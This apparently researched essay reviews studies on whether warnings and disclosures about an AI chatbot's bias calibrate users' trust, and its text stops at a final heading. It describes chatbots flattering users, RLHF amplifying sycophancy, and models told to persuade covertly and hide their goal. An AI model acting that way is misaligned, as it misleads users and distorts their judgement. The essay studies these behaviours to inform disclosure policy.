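# Does making an AI model's bias visible help users calibrate their trust in it?

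## What calibrated trust is, and the ways a bias can become visible

Trust in an AI model is calibrated when it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. The idea comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who have to decide when to let a machine carry on and when to step in. Chatbot users face a similar decision, but a chatbot can also be biased, meaning that it systematically favours some answers for reasons other than their truth or the user's interest. It may favour a sponsor's product, a political view, or whatever the user already thinks. Some American legislative proposals would put warning labels on chatbots, on the assumption that people who know about a bias can resist it.

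In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own past. Some used a version that the researchers had made agreeable, so that it took the user's side, and the rest used a version that was not agreeable. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also trusted the chatbot more. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a banner above the same kind of chat that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The banner lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing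 they were to make amends.

That result isn't puzzling, because trust and influence are different things. Trust is a user's belief about how much to count on a model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows the model's advice. Influence is how much the model changes the user's beliefs, choices or intentions, whether or not the user trusts it.

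In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. Influence can be separate from both trust and reliance. In the quarrel experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the chatbot not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, so many participants may have had little advice to follow or reject, but they could still have become more sure of themselves.

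Studies use the word "trust" in different ways. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) uses it for the behaviour that psychologists would call reliance. He also warns against inferring calibration from use or acceptance alone. Assessing calibration requires comparing the behaviour with evidence of how trustworthy the system is.

### Calibration and discrimination

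In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people go wrong with automation: misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. AI researchers now mostly use the terms overreliance and underreliance, as Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*. With advice, overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

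Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers don't account for how rare the dangerous condition is. The same problem applies to warnings about AI, since a banner shown with every answer gives a false alarm whenever the answer is good.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They separately define resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, someone might correctly believe that a chatbot is right four times in five overall, but trust its arithmetic and its judgments about quarrels equally when it is more accurate at one than the other. Their trust would have the right overall level but poor resolution. In practice, a user weighing one answer at a time needs discrimination, the ability to follow a model's right advice more often than its wrong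 advice.

A user's level of trust can change separately from their discrimination, which is their ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 questions and is right on 80. A user who answers without the advice is right half the time, whether the advice was good or bad. At first the user follows 90% of the advice and can't tell good from bad. A blanket warning would cut this to 70%, while a more specific cue would raise doubts only about the bad advice.

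| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Set aside | Of those, answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 77 |
| Blanket warning | 56 | 14 | 30 | 15 | 71 |
| Cue on bad advice | 72 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 83 |

The blanket warning stops the user from following four wrong pieces of advice, which gains two points, but it also makes the user reject sixteen right ones, which loses eight points. With the cue, the user still follows all the good advice they followed before and reworks twelve of the bad answers, which gains six points. Both users now follow less advice than before, and a questionnaire would probably show lower trust in both cases. A study that measured only trust would therefore not show that the first user did worse and the second did better.

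*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea. It defines reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and splits the points a person loses into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong occasions. The cued user in the table follows 78 pieces of advice. Someone who followed 78 at random would score about 73, so the cued user gains ten points purely by choosing better when to follow the AI.

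Their framework also clears up a contradiction in how researchers talk about overreliance. The unwarned user would have scored 80, three points more, by following all the model's advice, even though following 18 wrong pieces of advice and rejecting only 8 right ones looks like trusting too much. Telling this user to trust the model less is bad advice unless it comes with a way to tell which answers to doubt.

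This depends on the model being more accurate than the user. If the advice were right on only 40 questions, the same drop in how often users follow it, from 90% to 70%, would raise the score from 41 to 43, and a crude warning would help somewhat. Personal disputes may be closer to that case. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all from people the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. The sample leaves out people judged to be in the right, so it doesn't show the models' overall accuracy. Discrimination is also hard to measure in personal disputes because they have no answer key. An experiment in which the chatbot always takes the user's side can measure its influence, but not whether users would tell a fair verdict from a flattering one.

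A pattern like the middle row of the table has appeared in tasks with known correct answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The three interventions tested tended to reduce overreliance, but they also reduced useful reliance. A standing disclaimer was a partial exception, since it improved the balance on the logic questions but not on the bean estimates. A blanket warning can therefore work less crudely than in the example, perhaps because it prompts some people to check the answer.

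### What trust rests on, and where sycophancy comes from

Lee and See group the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its track record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its makers built it. In trust between people, purpose includes whether the other person has a motive to lie. Users routinely infer one from another, taking a good record as a sign of sound methods and good intentions. This inference can fail with a biased model. A shopping assistant might have an excellent record of finding products that match a description, even though its operator has set it to list a sponsor's products first.

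Sycophancy fits the scheme awkwardly because it can arise without anyone intending it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as a tendency to affirm what the user states or implies even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Researchers measure it in quite different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing the user's conduct, supporting the user's politics and failing to question how the user has framed a problem. A model can also flatter users by contradicting them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues call this wider pattern social sycophancy.

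Training on human approval tends to make a model agree with its users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more predicted reward, while keeping it close to the original. If the people comparing answers prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the final adjustment makes the language model agree more.

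Shapira and colleagues worked out when training amplifies a model's tendency to agree with users. In an idealised version of the procedure, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief half the time before training, and each endorsement earns one unit more reward than a correction. The rate of endorsement rises to 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. If the model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time before training, the rate would still be under 3% at β = 1. A large increase therefore requires both a reward that favours agreement and a model that gave both answers fairly often before training. The researchers found that rewards favoured agreement on an appreciable share of the benchmark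 questions they tested.

It also happened in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in small trials seemed to like it, which suggests that users' approval of a model is a poor test of whether it is biased in their favour.

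### How a user can come to see a bias

Users can sometimes notice a model's bias from how it behaves. A bias they notice this way is conspicuous, while one that an ordinary user would miss is hidden. In the experiment behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than the others, with an effect size d of 2.32. (The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small.) Participants who found the chatbot fawning trusted it less, but trust had almost no relation to how uncritically they thought it agreed with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes complaints from ChatGPT users that constant validation had made its feedback worthless.

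A notice can instead tell users about the bias, though notices vary widely in how much they reveal. An identity label, such as the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" that Ibrahim and colleagues showed some participants, reveals nothing about bias. Their sycophancy banner describes a tendency of the model. An intent disclosure goes further and states what someone has set the model to make the user think or do, such as choose a particular hotel. It applies to steering, where a company or an experimenter deliberately directs the model towards a view or a product.

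A confidence display hints at bias more indirectly. It puts a number or phrase beside each answer to show how likely the answer is to be right, but not why it might be wrong. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people guessed strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing confidence figures made them less likely to follow wrong predictions made with low confidence, but more likely to follow wrong predictions made with high confidence.

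Finally, an explanation or a statement of limits may expose the bias. An explanation gives the reasons for an answer so that the user can check them, and a statement of limits describes where the model tends to fail. Behzad and colleagues produced a statement of limits by training a second, simpler model on the first model's mistakes. They could then show participants how accurate the AI had been for people similar to the person in question.

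A notice about a bias mainly tells users about the model's purpose, a confidence figure about its performance, and an explanation about its process. Whether the information changes with each answer matters at least as much. A banner that stays the same cannot by itself show which answers are bad, so any improvement in telling good answers from bad has to come from the user, who might, for example, discount the chatbot's praise and take its criticism seriously. A confidence figure changes with each answer and can help users tell them apart, provided it is low when the model is wrong. Irlenbusch's general rule is that information improves calibration only when it helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, see the relevant limits, or judge when to object.

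Researchers disagree about how often disclosing a bias meets that standard. The optimists think people who know the direction of a model's bias can discount its advice in that direction and still use the rest. Others think disclosure changes people's opinion of the model, but the model still influences their beliefs and choices about as much as before. The most pessimistic think disclosure can leave people worse off than no disclosure, because they reject good advice along with the bad or feel protected when they are not.

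## The case that users can correct for a bias they are told about

People often deal with biased advisers. A shopper who learns that a sales assistant earns commission on one brand of washing machine can discount her praise for that brand and still believe her about which machines will fit under the counter. Optimists about disclosure think chatbot users could do the same, because they already know how to handle a salesperson and only need to be told that someone has set this chatbot to persuade them.

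If that is right, the wording of a notice should matter a great deal. An identity label should have little effect because it doesn't say what the chatbot is for, while an intent disclosure should reduce the chatbot's influence. Two researchers tested this prediction in July 2026, but the reasoning behind it comes from much older work on advertising and attitude change.

### What people already know about persuasion

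Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Over a lifetime of adverts and sales talk, people form ideas about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Friestad and Wright called this persuasion knowledge. In their model, consumers actively use a sales attempt to refine their opinion of the product and the seller.

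People use this knowledge when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them, because the realisation changes what the message means. Suppose a chatbot mentions a city that saved money after making its buses free, and the user takes this as plain information. If the user then learns that a campaign has told the chatbot to build support for free buses, they can see the example as one selected to persuade them, and may start to wonder about cities where the policy went badly. They might still decide that the example is a good one. In this model, coping includes analysing and interpreting a message as well as resisting it. The optimists' case depends on that wider sense, since a user with calibrated trust would accept a sound argument from an interested party.

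Some evidence suggests that people don't use what they know about persuasion until something prompts them. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who attend mainly to what they might gain with people who attend mainly to what they might lose. The second group is usually warier of marketers, but when the researchers raised the suspicion of manipulation beforehand, the first group reacted much like the second. According to the online textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people infer a persuasion motive more readily when the motive comes easily to mind and when they have attention to spare. A chatbot user in the middle of a task may have little attention to spare, which is a reason to state the motive clearly.

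The best evidence that understanding intent matters most comes from research on sponsored content, such as paid blog posts and product placements on television. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on disclosure notices. It separated recognising that something is advertising from understanding that the advertiser wants to change one's mind. People who recognised the advertising remembered the brand better but thought no worse of it. A rise of one standard deviation in understanding the intent, however, went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in people's opinion of the brand, while memory barely changed. These estimates are correlational, because the researchers measured what people understood and could not assign it to them, but they fit the pattern that the optimists' argument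 predicts.

The overall effects were small, however. Disclosure had a correlation of −0.11 with people's opinion of the brand and −0.02 with their intention to buy or otherwise act. The second correlation was not statistically significant, even with data from about 138,000 people. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a later meta-analysis, reports that persuasion knowledge usually makes people do more to cope with persuasion and judge marketers less favourably, but that results vary considerably. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, think the field has done better at showing such effects than at explaining them.

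### What forewarning adds

Experiments on forewarning test this more directly. Researchers warn some people that they are about to hear an argument against their own view, give the same argument to them and to an unwarned group, and compare the two groups' attitudes afterwards. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 such studies and found that the warned groups were less persuaded (d = −0.38). Warned people still ended up slightly closer to the argument's position than people who received neither the warning nor the argument (d = 0.21, in seven studies that included such a group).

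Wood and Quinn found that warnings work only under fairly demanding conditions. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants, for instance by telling students that a new university policy would begin at once or only in the distant future. Warnings had a large effect when the topic mattered (d = −0.92) and none when it did not (d = −0.01). In three experiments, two of them among those six, an unrelated task between the warning and the message eliminated the warning's effect. Resistance was strong in three experiments that had people write down their thoughts while they waited for the message. Warned people seem to resist by thinking up objections and reasons for their own view, so they need a motive and an opportunity to think.

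A conversation may give users a better chance to correct for bias than an advert does, since they are already typing about the topic and can answer back. Wood and Quinn suggest that a good warning would also urge people to think carefully about the issue. The warning may not need to come first. Eisend and colleagues found that notices shown after sponsored content lowered opinions of the brand more than notices shown earlier did, as one would expect if people can reinterpret what they have seen.

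A warning worded so that people expect a persuasive message can backfire, because they often move towards the message's position before hearing it. In Wood and Quinn's data, this shift was largest when people expected an expert. Wood and Quinn think it protects people from feeling gullible later, because they already partly agree before anyone tries to persuade them. The shift disappeared when researchers cancelled the message, and the warnings had their usual effect once people had heard the argument.

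A more serious difficulty is that nearly all of this research concerns messages that people disagree with, so warned participants were defending an opinion they already held. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, and a user who responds to a warning by thinking up reasons for their own view will end up agreeing with the chatbot. Wood and Quinn found only four studies that warned people of a message on their own side. Those studies measured attitudes before the message arrived, and the warnings had no significant effect. Forewarning research is therefore much stronger evidence that users can correct for bias toward a sponsor or political campaign than that they can correct for flattery.

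### A chatbot whose instructions users could read

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an identity label with an intent disclosure. They recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom, with quotas for sex, age and party. Each participant read one of 60 policy proposals and answered three questions about it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The participant then talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and answered the same questions again.

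The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to win the user's support, or deepen it if the user already agreed, using new facts and research findings instead of emotional appeals. They also told it not to reveal this goal. The instructions and the 60 proposals came from an earlier British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose four proposals from each of 15 policy areas, including Labour-leaning and Conservative-leaning positions, and picked ones on which chatbots had shifted people's views a good deal in that experiment. Their results therefore apply to issues on which AI persuasion works, and may not carry over to issues on which people have made up their minds.

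Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and the server that ran it had no information about which notice a participant had seen. The three groups differed only in what appeared on the screen around the chat:

- **No notice (509 people).** These participants saw a plain chat window.
- **Identity label (494 people).** Before the chat, a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge stated that the conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds. During the chat, a banner above and below the messages read, "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot."
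- **Intent disclosure (497 people).** The same card also had a highlighted box that began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The box gave the position that the chatbot would argue for and added that it had orders not to mention its aim. Below this, participants could read the opening part of the chatbot's real instructions, word for word, and a note that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. The banner read, "AI-generated content — this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion."

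Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the identity label, and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's initial support, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the difference between the intent disclosure and the label at −6.83 points (95% confidence interval −9.26 to −4.40). Before collecting data, they had set 3.7 points as the smallest effect that would matter, and they could rule out a label effect that large in either direction.

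The other measures moved in the same pattern.

| Outcome | Scale | Label compared with no notice | Intent disclosure compared with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy | 0–100 | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Persuasion knowledge | 1–7 | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Counterarguing | 1–7 | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was manipulative | 1–7 | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0–100 | +1.35 | −5.02 |
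| Anger | 1–7 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 1–7 | −0.05 | −0.34 |
| Wish to penalise the campaign's sponsor | 1–7 | −0.04 | +0.35 |

The intent disclosure's effects were all statistically significant except the one on anger, while none of the label's were. Anger was low in every group, averaging below 2 on the seven-point scale. People who saw the intent disclosure became more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments and liked the chatbot somewhat less. In their messages, about 15% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so they were not avoiding the chatbot's arguments by leaving early.

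The disclosure lowered participants' opinion of both the chatbot and the campaign. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more likely to say that an organisation using them was untrustworthy and should be held to account. The identity label did not have these effects.

### Why the label failed and the instructions worked

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the label failed because it told participants what they already knew. Asked afterwards whom they had been talking to, 98% of those who had seen no notice said an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing a label. Participants did notice the real label, since 97.8% of those who saw it could recall it. The intent disclosure, by contrast, gave people new information, which should trigger critical thinking according to the persuasion knowledge model.

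This explanation is probably right about the label, but it understates how much users without a notice already suspected. The persuasion knowledge scale measured whether people thought the chatbot had been trying to influence them and whether they had been aware of it. People with no notice averaged about 4.6 out of 7, and the intent disclosure raised this to about 5.2. Many participants without a notice must have suspected that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which is unsurprising since it belonged to a campaign and kept citing evidence for one side, but they still moved 12.6 points. The disclosure may have helped by making people certain of the chatbot's intent before its first argument, so they could read everything that followed with that in mind.

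The disclosure may also have worked because it exposed dishonesty. Participants learned both that the campaign wanted to persuade them and that it had ordered the chatbot to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they disclosed the intent, the method and the order to conceal together, so they can't say how much each contributed. If learning about the concealment caused most of the effect, a chatbot that was open about its aims would lose much less influence when its operator published its instructions. The researchers also asked about counterarguing only after they had asked about the policy, so they can't show that arguing back reduced the persuasion, although that would fit the forewarning research.

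The average also includes people who did not take in the intent disclosure. Only 79% of those who saw it could correctly recall it at the end. Assuming the disclosure affected only people who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

### Whether less persuasion means better judgement

Halving a chatbot's influence is an improvement only if the chatbot had too much influence to begin with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the chatbot's factual claims with an automated procedure that Hackenburg and colleagues had validated against professional fact-checkers. The procedure rated 95.7% of 12,681 claims as accurate, and in about three-quarters of the conversations with any checkable claims, it rated all of them as accurate. People therefore had few false claims to reject, and rejecting those few can't explain most of the drop in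 influence. They must also have given less weight to true claims.

That could still be sensible. A campaigner can mislead people with only true statements by leaving out the ones that point the other way, so someone who knows that the evidence is one-sided has good reason to move less. How much less depends on what the omitted evidence would have shown. If a balanced briefing on a policy would have raised support by 5 points, people with no notice moved 7.6 points too far, and people with the intent disclosure moved only 1.3 points too far. If it would have raised support by 11 points, people with no notice moved only 1.6 points too far, and people with the disclosure moved almost 5 points too little. The experiment didn't include a balanced briefing, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

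Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, which suggests the effect is real but doesn't show that users could tell strong arguments from weak ones. Users who could would resist weak cases much more than strong ones, and the experiment did not measure how strong the case for each policy was. Its counterarguing questions asked whether people had looked for flaws, argued against the chatbot in their heads and thought of contrary information, so someone who weighed an argument carefully and found it sound would have scored low. Wood and Quinn describe warned people as thinking in a biased way to defend what they already believe, and the answers to these questions can't be used to distinguish that from a fair assessment.

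The experiment establishes the first half of the optimists' case, that ordinary users will discount what a chatbot tells them once they know its purpose. It leaves open whether they discount by roughly the right amount. They may instead be giving every argument from a chatbot they know is designed to persuade about half the weight they otherwise would.

The effect may not last. Participants saw the disclosure once, on a card they could not skip for ten seconds, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to it. The advertising research gives some support to this worry. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosures hurt people's opinion of a brand less over the years, while their effect on persuasion knowledge stayed about the same, which may mean that people still noticed the sponsorship but minded it less. The forewarning studies showed the opposite trend, with more resistance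 in later experiments. Both trends compare different people in different years, so they don't show how one person would respond to seeing the same banner every day.

Finally, users can rely on an intent disclosure only if the company or campaign that writes it is honest. An operator could describe a sales pitch as "personalised guidance" and leave users feeling safer than they are. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the law should make such disclosures binding and open to audit, in addition to the identity labels that EU law has required of chatbots since August 2026. Quoting the instructions would help auditors, who could compare the text on the card with the text on the server. The two researchers' results also suggest that a voluntary scheme would struggle, because the campaign that disclosed its aims lost half its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, and a rival that disclosed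 nothing would have avoided both losses.

An audit of this kind can catch only what someone has written down. A chatbot that flatters its users because people rewarded flattery during its training may have no instruction to quote and no campaign behind it. In that case, an honest operator can only describe the tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with a banner, which did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence.

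## The case that warnings change opinions of the model but not its influence

People who expect warnings to fail argue that a warning changes what users consciously think of a chatbot, but that the chatbot influences them in other ways. Users warned about flattery have a reason to think less of the chatbot, but they may still enjoy being agreed with. The chatbot may also make them feel understood, or supply words that they come to regard as their own. Users could therefore believe the warning, trust the chatbot less and still be just as persuaded. On this view, the remedy is to change the model.

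Ibrahim and colleagues think sycophancy may be harder to discount than misinformation. A reader warned about a false news story can set it aside or look up its claim about the outside world, but flattery changes how users see themselves, which they have nowhere to look up.

### Four versions of the same chat

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed data from 2,610 of them. Participants read short descriptions of ambiguous disputes over things like excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, until one resembled an experience of their own. They then discussed that experience with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

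The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat:

- **No banner.**
- **Basic banner.** This identified the chatbot as AI.
- **Sycophancy banner.** This added the warning that the chatbot might side with users even when they were wrong.
- **Impact banner.** This repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being."

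Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how much they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of willingness to make amends. The table gives each banner's effect (d) compared with no banner, with 95% confidence intervals for the two measures of influence.

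| Outcome | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (is it honest and well-meaning?) | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (is it competent?) | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
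| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two banners that mentioned sycophancy significantly lowered every rating of the chatbot in the table, though the effects were small. No banner significantly changed either measure of influence, and none made the chatbot seem less understanding, validating or caring.

A non-significant result can mean that a banner has no useful effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest benefit that would matter was d = 0.15, with a benefit meaning that participants felt less in the right or were more willing to make amends. They would conclude that a banner had failed only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lay below that threshold.

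By that rule, only two of the six results clearly show failure, those for the basic and impact banners on willingness to make amends. The basic banner's interval for feeling in the right reaches 0.15 after rounding, which makes that result borderline. The other three intervals extend to benefits of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so those results are inconclusive. These numbers fit the abstract's statement that the sycophancy warning "does not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence. The paper's title and introduction go further and claim that warnings do not reduce the influence at all.

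The experiment was always likely to leave some results unsettled. With about 650 people in each group, each estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so a banner could meet the test for failure only if its estimated benefit was below about 0.04.

The contrast between opinion and influence is also not very sharp. The impact banner lowered performance trust by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.09, and only the first effect was statistically significant. But the two effects are nearly the same size, and the researchers compared each with no banner without comparing them with each other. The contrast is clearer between moral trust, which the impact banner lowered by 0.16, and people's intentions to make amends, on which it had almost no effect.

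But even on the most favourable reading, the chatbot keeps most of its influence. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the agreeable chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they were by about one point compared with the other version. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, which would be large for a seven-point scale, a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations would be worth 0.4 points, less than half of that increase. The intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested on a campaign chatbot reduced persuasion by the equivalent of about d = 0.28, which is outside all six intervals in the table. A sycophancy banner therefore probably reduces the influence of flattery less than a full statement of intent reduces political persuasion.

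Every participant in the banner experiment talked to the sycophantic model, so the experiment can't show how much of their confidence came from the chatbot. Someone describing an ambiguous quarrel may have felt in the right before the conversation, and may have been right. The experiment also can't show whether the banner would have lowered trust in a non-sycophantic chatbot just as much. Finding out would take a second set of groups, with and without the banner, talking to a model that sometimes disagreed.

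Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) as showing that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### Biased suggestions in the user's own writing

Autocomplete can influence people without any conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggested continuations from OpenAI's GPT-3 whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The researchers added hidden instructions before the writer's text, and again just before the latest sentence, so that the suggestions kept supporting one side even when the writer was arguing for the other. Both the posts and the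 writers' answers to a later survey moved towards the model's side.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a warning would help. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and a control group had no AI help. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the AI's position than the control group. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than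 the list.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and included the warnings. The researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some people received a warning before they wrote, and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Both groups still moved towards the AI's position, and neither notice reduced the shift.

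This experiment avoids one weakness of the banner study because it had a control group without the AI and a record of what people thought beforehand. The control group's opinions did not shift, so there was a clear effect that the warnings could have reduced. It is harder to say how completely the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan both that they had not made "any dent" in the shift and that they had not "reliably" reduced it, and the second claim leaves open the possibility of some reduction. The second experiment had at least four groups, averaging at most about 275 people each. Comparing two groups of that size would ordinarily leave a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations, wider than in the banner study, although knowing people's earlier opinions would narrow it.

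Accounts of the warning also differ. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, while Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people to be careful because the AI would be biased. None of these descriptions mentions which side the AI would favour. People told only that suggestions may be biased have to work out the direction while writing, and about three-quarters of those who used the assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. The result is therefore good evidence that general cautions don't reduce the AI's influence, but weaker evidence that a notice such as "this tool will argue against the death penalty" wouldn't.

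*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied whether warned writers would correct a biased text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political propositions. An AI model also wrote a paragraph on each proposition, based on the writer's rating, bullet points or paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. The AI versions made the writers seem more confident and more politically extreme to readers who did not know about the AI. Most writers said they would object to seeming more extreme.

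The researchers wanted to know whether writers accepted these paragraphs because they were unaware of the distortion or because they thought it was worth accepting for better prose. They repeated the task with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. The pop-up was either a warning that AI tends to make writers' political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, a notice that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or a list of all four effects. None of the pop-ups significantly changed how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it.

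Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That may be too strong, because the pop-ups described a general tendency and did not show writers how their own paragraph would look to a reader. A writer could accept that AI often exaggerates and still think this paragraph was fine. In the main study, about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing, yet AI help made readers less accurate in judging what writers had reported about themselves. Each pop-up went to fewer than 200 writers, so the pop-up study could have missed a change of several percentage points. It also measured reliance, meaning whether people kept the text, and not whether the text changed their minds.

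### Why influence might survive a warning

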